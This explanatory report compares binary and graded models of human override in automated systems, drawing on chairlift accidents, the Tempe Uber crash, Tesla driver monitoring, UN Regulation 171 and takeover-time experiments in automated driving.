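# Graded and binary models of human override in automated control systems

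## What it takes for a person to override a machine

Human override is a person's ability to overrule or stop a system that otherwise runs by itself. Chairlifts, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and partly self-driving cars all depend on it. Engineers and lawmakers describe this ability using one of two models. A binary model treats the person as either able to intervene or unable to. A graded model treats the ability as a matter of degree that varies with attention, information, workload and time. The choice of model affects who is blamed after an accident and what a manufacturer has to test beforehand.

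A chairlift is a simple case. On 29 December 2019, at a ski area in southern British Columbia, an attendant stopped the lift at the bottom so that four people on foot could get on, then told the operator at the top which chair they were on. People on foot cannot slide away from a moving chair, so the top operator had to slow the lift and stop it for them. During the ride of about nine minutes, the operator went into the lift hut, lost focus and forgot about the passengers, according to *Incident Summary #II-964492-2020* from Technical Safety BC, the province's safety regulator. Three of the passengers got off at full speed. The operator saw them on the ramp, remembered, and stopped the lift from the hut. By then the fourth passenger had ridden past the unloading point, and jumped or fell about two metres as the lift stopped, fracturing a vertebra. The operator had adequate training and had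 passed the examination for the job.

Saying that this operator "could have stopped the lift" might mean several different things. The operator had override authority, which is the permission and the working means to overrule or stop an automated system. The operator's readiness, which is how well placed a person is at a given moment to use that authority correctly and in time, changed during the ride. It was presumably high when the message arrived from below and very low nine minutes later. The override is the stop that the operator actually carried out. It came outside the time budget, which is the time between the moment intervention becomes necessary and the moment it is too late. The nine minutes were only a warning and not part of the budget, which opened as the chair neared the top and closed at the unloading point.

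An operator may also have the authority to stop a machine but not to take the action that would help. In a fatal accident at Vail, Colorado, a passenger hung by their clothing from a chairlift that had stopped. A witness told the operator to reverse the lift, and the operator answered that this needed permission, according to the police report quoted in Always Mountain Time's *In Vail chairlift death, ‘lift operator was not paying attention’*.

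### The steps of an override

To override a machine in time, a person has to get through four steps, and then the machine has to do its part:

1. Notice that something needs attention.
2. Understand what is going wrong.
3. Decide to intervene, and how.
4. Act: press the button, take the wheel, reject the output.
5. The system obeys, soon enough to change the outcome.

The *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a 2022 method from US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff, uses nearly the same breakdown to estimate how often plant operators will fail at a task. It divides a human action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and execution, and adds coordination where several teams have to work together. Failure at any one of these generally defeats the whole action, so the chances of success at each step multiply. If a person has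 a 95% chance of getting through each of the five steps described above, given success at the step before, the override succeeds only about 77% of the time.

After an accident it can be hard to tell which step failed. At Nelson, British Columbia, in January 2018, two seven-year-old boys boarded a chairlift badly, and one of them later fell several metres. Technical Safety BC's *Incident Summary Report II-644301-2018* attributes this partly to an attendant who failed to notice the bad loading, but it also records the lift operator's statement that both boys had landed half on the seat and then squirmed onto it. If that is right, the operator did notice the problem but wrongly concluded that it had resolved itself. The lift responded to a stop command a little later, given for another passenger while the boy was hanging from the chair near the third tower, but stopping did not help him.

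*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would have exposed the faults. Asking overseers whether they feel in control is therefore a poor way to measure their readiness to override a system.

A person needs willingness as well as knowledge to decide to override a machine. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list willingness separately from authority, skill and awareness of the situation, and they ask separately whether any suitable intervention is available. The computer scientist John McDermid writes in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) that people may hesitate to override technology they have learnt to trust. Stopping the machine is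 also not always the right choice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives the example of a robot that is balancing or bearing a load, where an immediate stop can cause harm.

The last step, in which the override takes effect, depends on the machine and the organisation around it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give a person influence, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards the person's objections by default. In both cases the overseer can notice, understand, decide and act faultlessly and still have no influence.

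### What comes in degrees

Graded models differ in what they measure. Some grade readiness, for instance by scoring how closely a driver is watching the road. Others grade the share of control the person has. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a car that parks itself. The driver might pause it until a group of small children has passed, take over the steering and pedals for a while, or let the car keep parking but make it turn back farther from a tree. Each option leaves the driver with a different amount of the work. A third kind of model grades the probability that an override succeeds.

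These quantities can vary independently. A driver who steers by hand while half asleep has full control but little readiness, while an alert supervisor of a self-steering car has little control but high readiness. Readiness describes the person, but the probability of success also depends on the emergency. The same supervisor will probably cope if given ten seconds to respond and almost certainly fail if given half a second.

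Time links them. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe the quantity that nuclear analysts want as the probability that the time an operator requires exceeds the time available before undesired consequences. Turned round, this gives the basic relation for any override. Let $R$ be the response time, counted from the moment intervention becomes necessary until the system has obeyed, and let $B$ be the time budget. Then

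$$P(\text{timely override}) = P(R < B).$$

$R$ has to include the machine's own stopping time, since the chairlift passenger fell while the lift was already slowing down.

An NRC worked example compares a bell-shaped curve of required times with a fixed 60 seconds. As a hypothetical illustration, if response times are normally distributed with a mean of 45 seconds and a standard deviation of 10 seconds, a 60-second budget is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so about 93% of responses arrive in time. With a 45-second budget, only 50% do.

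The time budget is usually uncertain too. In *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) developed guidance for representing the time available as a distribution. If the budget in the example still averages 60 seconds but varies independently of the response time, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, the chance of a timely override falls from 93% to about 80%. The operator is no slower, but some emergencies leave less time than average.

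This test checks only whether a response is in time, so a fast but mistaken action would pass. The NRC method therefore makes one estimate for failures of thinking and acting and another for running out of time, then combines them. Still, the relation shows when a binary model is good enough. In the example, practically every response is in time with a budget of two minutes, and practically none is with five seconds, so a yes-or-no answer works in both cases. It becomes inaccurate when the budget is about as long as the response.

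### In the loop, on the loop, and levels of automation

Designers often describe the person's position relative to a loop, the repeating cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. According to Herrmann, a person in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle. A clerk who must approve each loan a program proposes is in the loop. A person on the loop supervises while the system acts by itself, and steps in only occasionally, like a driver whose car is steering itself down a motorway.

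Neither phrase specifies how much the person contributes. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little judgement if "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. More generally, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, treats approval as largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, authority, and a means of changing the outcome.

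The work can also be divided more finely. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), researchers had traditionally assigned each task either to the human or to the machine, and intermediate levels attracted interest as a way to keep operators involved. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. At level 10 it does the whole job and may never tell the person. Human override at level 6 depends on the person heeding the warning and using the stop button, which did not happen on the chairlift.

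Driving has a similar scale. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which this report calls supervised driving, the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road throughout. Level 3, or conditional automation, lets the driver look away but requires a response to a takeover request, the car's signal asking a person to resume control. At Levels 4 and 5, the car doesn't rely on anyone to take over. Both scales grade how work is divided between person and machine, so a Level 2 car remains at Level 2 even when its driver falls asleep. They are therefore not graded models of override, despite having many steps.

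### Why watching erodes the ability to step in

Dividing work between a person and a machine also changes the person over time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic argument for this, and is mostly about industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they regard human operators as unreliable, then leave those operators with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, including emergencies.

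Operators' physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, but after a long spell of monitoring may perform like a beginner, making the process swing back and forth around the target. Yet a takeover usually means that something is wrong and the operator needs more than ordinary skill. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have this experience.

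Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Those who ran plants manually might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic controller has no time to do this and must act on minimal information. The controller can also compensate for a developing fault, so that nothing looks unusual until the fault is beyond control.

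Overriding a machine also requires attention. Citing laboratory work from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings is of limited help, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. She suggested, among other things, that operators take manual control for a short period each shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

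The paper's argument rests on earlier studies and industrial experience. It does not measure how fast an operator's readiness declines, and one cannot assume that the half-hour figure applies to a motorway or a chairlift. But it does explain why a person can keep the same authority to override a machine for years while becoming less able to use it.

### The first-sight case for each model

A binary model makes responsibility clear, because everybody can know whether the person or the machine is in charge at any moment. It also produces rules that an inspector can test, such as requiring a working stop button, a trained operator on duty, and software that lets its user reject a recommendation. Where events are very fast, it is correct to say simply that a person cannot override the machine. Bainbridge held that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response,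 and that nobody should build the plant if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. McDermid likewise recommends an automated off switch where people lack the time to act and shutting down is safe, and gives the example of stock exchanges that suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range.

But the chairlift operator would have passed all those inspections. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. A binary rule can hide such an arrangement because a name on a duty roster may be enough to satisfy it.

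A graded model fits human behavior better than a binary one. The NRC method adjusts its estimates for 20 influences on performance, including noise, visibility, staffing and training. A graded model can also show differences between systems that a binary model would class together as having human oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

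A graded measure requires someone to choose what to measure and then decide how much is enough. An 80% chance of stopping in time may be good enough for a conveyor belt but is plainly not good enough for a reactor. A regulator or designer eventually has to set a threshold, which turns the graded measure into the basis for a yes-or-no rule. The definition that Sterz and colleagues propose also combines graded and binary elements. A person oversees a system effectively "if and only if" that person has sufficient causal power over it, suitable access to knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Under this definition, oversight is either effective or not, but "sufficient" and "suitable" are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the system and the risk.

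## Supervised driving: the Tempe crash and Tesla's driver monitoring

A driver who supervises a self-steering car has complete override authority. Pressing the brake or turning the wheel takes control back at once, and the driver remains responsible for the car throughout. But the driver may not be ready to intervene. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the person in the driver's seat was looking at something else. Tesla and its regulators have argued for years about how a car should check that its driver is watching the road.

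### Tempe, second by second

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo SUV with an experimental system that did all the driving on premapped routes. During tests, an operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, as in supervised driving. The company instructed operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March, the car struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash using the car's data and footage from a camera facing the operator.

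| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Registers an unknown object partly in the lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
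| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent; holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly registered her as a new object, either standing still or moving along the next lane, while she walked steadily across the road.

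The system deliberately waited one second when avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could step in. It gave no alert when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The design relied mainly on the operator in an emergency, but in Tempe the first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

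According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. The lower figure counts from the moment the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, and the higher one from the first radar detection. Both figures seem low. The board apparently subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time remaining before impact, but braking would also have delayed the car's arrival at the point of impact. At 44 mph, with the 0.92 g of braking that police measured as possible there, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, a distance it covered in about 1.1 seconds at full speed. Full braking could therefore have begun as late as 1.1 seconds before impact, which gives an attentive driver nearly 3 seconds from the end of the curve. The operator looked up at about the last moment when full braking could still have stopped the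 car in time.

She had looked away from the road repeatedly during the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes or so she looked there 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road, one lap earlier. She told investigators that she had been attending to a tablet for logging events, but its data recorded no interaction at the time, and a television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip.

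About 19 minutes before the crash, though, an alert had sounded because the automated system was disengaging, and the operator took manual control 3 seconds later. She could respond to an alert, but she was not doing her job of watching for dangers that set off no alarm.

### Who was watching the operator

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is the drop in attention that occurs when a system rarely fails. This operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and nobody at Uber was checking whether she was paying attention. The board calls her longest glance away from the road deliberate distraction, but it also treats her distraction as a typical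 effect of complacency. The two descriptions are somewhat inconsistent, and only the first is directly supported by evidence.

Uber could have checked on the operator using the camera that already faced the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, reviews caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, but investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's video. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The remaining operator had no second person to help keep watch and had the extra task of logging events.

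When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second person back and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera system chimed when the person in that seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, which does not depend on the operator.

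### Hands on the wheel as a test of attention

Private motorists have no supervisor to review their video, so the car has to monitor them. Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering, called Autosteer. For years it mainly checked for torque, or twisting force, on the steering wheel. A hand resting on the wheel slightly resists its movements, and the car treats this resistance as a sign that the driver is there. The test is binary, so the driver either applies enough torque to pass or gets warnings after applying too little for too long.

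Checking for hands on the wheel can fail in both directions. A watchful driver with a light grip may set off a warning, while InsideEVs recounts that an orange jammed into the wheel of an older Tesla could prevent one. A harder problem is the driver who has both hands on the wheel but isn't paying attention.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles and other obstacles. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 crashes in which the data indicated that drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds before the crash. Where footage existed, the emergency crews or their vehicles had been visible for an average of eight seconds. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alert until the last minute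 before the collision, and four gave none at all.

Eleven crashes cannot show how often drivers with their hands on the wheel are paying attention, because they leave out the many uneventful journeys. They do show that a driver could pass the test and still do nothing when there were several seconds to react. The full investigation found the same pattern in 78 crashes, where drivers had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer in time, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities", meaning that the system required too little evidence of attention for the amount of driving it did.

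In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all it had ever sold in the United States (Automotive Fleet, *Tesla Recalls More Than 2 Million Vehicles*, 2023). The remedy was a software update that did not require a garage visit. Tesla acknowledged in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* that the prominence and scope of Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and promised additional ones. These were meant to make warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion (a driver's uncertainty about what the car is currently doing by itself), but they did not change the driver's task.

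According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but voluntarily recalled the cars to resolve the investigation. Tesla had identified nine warranty claims that might be related to the problem. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

### Cabin cameras and sleeping drivers

Tesla's cars now also use a cabin camera to track the driver's eyes and head, alongside steering input. This closes the most obvious gap in the torque test, which an orange wedged in the steering wheel could pass. But some owners have defeated the camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026).

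Popa's article concerns a letter that Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary in September 2026. Krishnamoorthi asked whether the camera still works when a driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens, and wanted answers by 30 September. He was responding to an NBC News investigation of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable system, which also steers through city streets but still requires the driver to keep watch. NBC had found 43 videos of owners "asleep or otherwise distracted", so some were awake, although the headline suggests otherwise. It also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner who admitted sleeping in the car described automation complacency: "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

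Tesla states in its manual that the driver stays responsible, and the videos don't refute this. They do show that the monitoring can fail to stop a driver from sleeping through at least part of a journey, but nobody can use them to calculate how often this happens without knowing how many trips went unfilmed.

The letter also objects to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. The objection is reasonable, because a drowsy driver is less ready to override the system that the message recommends. Tesla could answer that a drowsy driver is safer with automatic steering than without it. That may be true for the next few minutes, but the overall effect on safety is less clear if the message also makes people more willing to set off tired.

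### UN Regulation 171: a warning in steps

European rules are meant to address inattention before the driver falls asleep. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries, covers supervised driving systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. It treats override authority as binary. The driver must be able to override or switch off the system at any time, and overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons of force, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram weight.

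The regulation prescribes a sequence of warnings to keep the driver ready. The car must monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, it must react within the time limits below, counted from when the hands leave the wheel or the eyes leave the parts of the scene that matter for driving, which do not include the dashboard.

| Latest moment for each step | Eyes away | Hands off |
|---|---|---|
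| First request | 5 s | 5 s (10 s if the eyes are on the road) |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s (20 s) |
| Order to take direct control | 13 s | None required |
| Start of an automatic safe stop | 18 s | 25 s (30 s) |

Manufacturers may warn earlier or skip steps. If a driver's inattention triggers more than one automatic stop, the system must remain unavailable until the car is restarted. Conditional automation has separate rules on availability.

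The sequence relies on binary tests, although it looks graded. At any instant, the system classes the driver's hands as on or off the wheel and the eyes as on or off the road, and its response escalates the longer the driver fails a test. Looking back at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds can be enough to count as attentive again. Some researchers instead use camera images to score readiness on a continuous scale.

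Although the regulation did not exist at the time of the Tempe crash, its limits can be applied to the recordings. The 26.5-second glance would have triggered the whole sequence, and the car would have begun to stop within 18 seconds. The final glance lasted only about 5 seconds, so a car that waited as long as the regulation allows would have issued its first request just as the operator looked up. The regulation also tells manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances, for example by issuing a request immediately, but leaves the method to them. The operator's 23 glances in three minutes should surely qualify.

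A car at 130 km/h travels 180 metres in five seconds. A shorter limit would catch more lapses, but it would also produce more warnings for drivers who are only checking the speedometer, and people learn to ignore or defeat a system that warns them too often.

### The European approval

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle regulator, the RDW, approved Tesla's supervised system under Regulation 171. By September five more countries had accepted the Dutch certificate without doing their own tests, as the EU's mutual recognition rules allow. Approval for the whole EU requires a vote by member states in a technical committee.

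Tesla's safety case has substance. Popa reports that the Dutch approval followed eighteen months of work, 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe and checks against more than 400 requirements. Dutch drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on. Together with eye tracking, these steps require far more of drivers than the torque test did. Tesla also offered in October to rename the system (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*), and in Europe it is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Regulation 171 warns that misleading marketing terms can cause overreliance, and the name "Full Self-Driving" did not suit a system that needs constant supervision.

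Western European roads see roughly one death for every 200 million kilometres of driving, so the 1.6 million kilometres driven can expose frequent faults but provide almost no evidence about fatal crashes. The case therefore rests largely on the 400 requirements and how well the system met them. The public cannot examine those results because the assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested confidentiality in 2024.

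The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based road safety organisation, warned in April in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads, based on a single national approval. In June, ETSC wrote to EU transport ministers, arguing that a crash in the United States had highlighted a gap in European oversight.

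Tesla's supporters can reply to the objection about process that Europe normally approves cars through mutual recognition, and that the Dutch regulator has seen the evidence even if the public has not. That reply would be more convincing if outside experts could also read the file. The objection about scope is stronger. If drivers may take their hands off the wheel, the check on their attention depends mainly on the camera. City streets also leave less time for an override than open motorways do. In Tempe, the total time available for an override was shorter than the five seconds that Regulation 171 allows before the first warning about the driver's eyes.

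Governments have still been moving towards approval. Germany's transport minister backed it in October. According to Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (2026), Italy's support in November brought the total to 12 of the 27 member states, three short of the number required. On 4 December, Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported that France would also vote in favour.

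The committee has discussed the system twice without voting. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the next meeting is on 15 December 2026 and that its draft agenda is the first to include a possible vote. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, also describes a vote on that date as possible. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission still wants safety-related changes before it will grant approval.

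### What hands and eyes leave out

Torque on the steering wheel is evidence about only one step in an override, acting, because it indicates that something, usually a hand, is in a position to steer. Gaze is evidence about noticing, because drivers rarely notice what they are not looking at. Neither signal reveals much about whether the driver understands the problem or will decide to intervene. The drivers in the 11 crashes with hands on the wheel may have been looking elsewhere, or they may have been watching the road and trusting the car to brake, and torque data cannot show which.

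Eye tracking would have detected at least the longer glances that the operator in Tempe took away from the road, but it would not detect that a driver facing the road is thinking about work. Regulation 171 states that current monitoring cannot directly assess this kind of disengagement. Yet it defines driver disengagement as "the system's determination" that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene, so a distracted driver who keeps looking ahead counts as engaged.

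## Takeover-time experiments: how long drivers need to resume control

In conditional automation, the person in the driver's seat is the fallback user, who may be reading or watching a film when the takeover request comes. The car must therefore detect a problem early enough for a distracted person to resume driving. At 120 km/h, each extra second of warning requires detecting a stationary obstacle 33 metres farther away.

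Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how quickly drivers respond to a request to resume control. They usually measure takeover time, the time from the request to the driver's response. Takeover time varies continuously, but carmakers and regulators want to use it to answer the yes-or-no question of whether a given time budget is long enough.

### The standard experiment

The participant sits in a simulator, often a real car body facing screens, and switches on the automation. While the car drives itself, the participant reads, plays a game or does a memory exercise such as the n-back task, which involves saying whether each item matches the one n places earlier. The car then reaches something it cannot handle, typically a crashed vehicle blocking its lane, and sounds a takeover request.

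The researchers choose the time budget, here the time from the request until the car would hit the obstacle. They record takeover time and, in the better experiments, the quality of the manoeuvre: how hard the driver brakes or swerves, whether the driver checks the mirrors, and how close the car comes to a collision.

### Five seconds or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator and told them that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring. The car drove at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while the participants did a visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal a crash, and the takeover request sounded. At that moment, half of the participants were five seconds from the crash and the other half were seven seconds away. The middle lane was empty, so they could either brake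 or steer around the crash. A separate group drove the same route by hand, with no warning sound.

| | 5-second warning | 7-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking, after automated driving | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering, after automated driving | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration, after automated driving | 0.69 g | 0.58 g |
| Average peak acceleration, manual drivers | 0.29 g | 0.18 g |

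Drivers with less time reacted more than a second sooner but handled the situation worse. They braked more and checked their mirrors and blind spots less, and three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Most drivers in each group didn't look over their shoulder before changing lanes, so some might have hit a car in their blind spot if one had been there.

The groups were small, with 15 and 13 people left after exclusions, and the difference between their peak accelerations was not statistically significant. But people who had been using the automation and got seven seconds of warning still braked or swerved about twice as hard as manual drivers who had only five.

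Seven seconds nevertheless became something of a convention. Alexander Eriksson's 2017 thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, credits Gold and colleagues with finding that drivers need at least seven seconds to resume control safely, and suggests that this finding inspired the timings in several later experiments. But Gold and colleagues' 2013 experiment tested only two warning times, and even with the longer one, drivers resuming control performed worse than those who had been driving manually. Two 2025 papers from Delft University of Technology, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* and *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, still use a seven-second time budget.

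### Drivers in no hurry

Most handovers would not be emergencies. A car that can drive itself only on motorways has to hand back control at every exit, and each exit is predictable miles in advance. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, therefore ran an experiment without an obstacle. Their 26 participants drove in a simulator at 70 mph, and every 30 to 45 seconds a voice asked them to resume control or told them that automation was available. The researchers told participants to comply only when they felt it was safe. On one of the drives, participants read a magazine while the car drove itself.

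The median takeover time was 4.6 seconds without the magazine and 6.1 seconds with it. Individual times ranged from just under 2 seconds to 25.7 seconds, and the longest came from the drive without a magazine. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton argued that designers should accommodate the full range instead of the mean or median. Eriksson added that allowing only seven seconds for a routine handover could make drivers swerve or brake harshly unnecessarily.

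The range is a sound basis for planning motorway exits, but it doesn't show that anyone needs 25 seconds in an emergency, because the participants had no reason to rush. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, put the median delay at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds more than in experiments with time pressure. Some of the difference is presumably due to participants finishing what they were reading before they took over.

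### Results from 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

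The researchers also compared conditions within the same study, which is the fairest way to isolate a cause.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate (few studies) | −0.54 s |
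| Some takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone (few studies) | −1.41 s |

A statistical model that combined several factors gave similar results. For an urgent situation with an audible request and a visual task that left the hands free, it predicted a takeover time of 2.15 seconds. Low urgency raised this to 3.43 seconds, a handheld device to 2.71, and the lack of an audible signal to 2.66. Age had no consistent effect, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

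Urgency has a large influence on takeover time because motivation matters as well as ability. Drivers with more time use it to look around and adjust their seat. A handheld device reduces ability because the driver has to put it down and move both arms to the wheel, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues recommend prohibiting handheld tasks wherever a takeover might be urgent. Their graded evidence therefore supports a binary rule that is fairly easy to check.

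### What counts as taking over

Studies differ in which driver action ends the measured takeover time. Gold and colleagues required two degrees of steering or 10% of the brake pedal's travel, to exclude accidental touches. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, the driver has to press a "takeover" button. *Highly automated driving* accepts use of a pedal, the wheel or a button. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), a paper on tests with real vehicles, instead uses "takeover time" for the time left between the driver's response and the collision, so a slower driver has a shorter takeover time.

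The choice of endpoint affects the result even within one experiment. Gold's seven-second group took an average of 3.10 seconds to brake and 3.65 seconds to steer. The difference between touching a control and driving steadily can be much larger. Suppose a driver touches the wheel after 1.5 seconds, turns it deliberately after 2.5 and stops weaving after 8. Any of these figures could be the takeover time, but with a seven-second budget, the driver takes over in time only by the first two measures.

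A driver's first contact with the controls shows that they have responded, but the safety of people in the next lane depends on steady steering, so it seems best to measure both. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, do something like this in DeepTake, software that predicts takeovers from data about the driver and the car. It makes three separate predictions: whether the driver will respond at all (yes or no), how quickly (three grades), and how well (three grades). Response time is measured up to when the driver presses two buttons on the wheel, and quality depends on how far the car then moves sideways. A driver who presses both buttons promptly but stays in the blocked lane gets a good time and a low quality score.

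### From response times to a chance of success

The earlier example of $P(R < B)$, the chance of a timely override, used a bell curve, but takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, fits them better. If $m$ is the median response time, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the logarithms and $B$ the time budget, then

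$$P(R < B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(B/m)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

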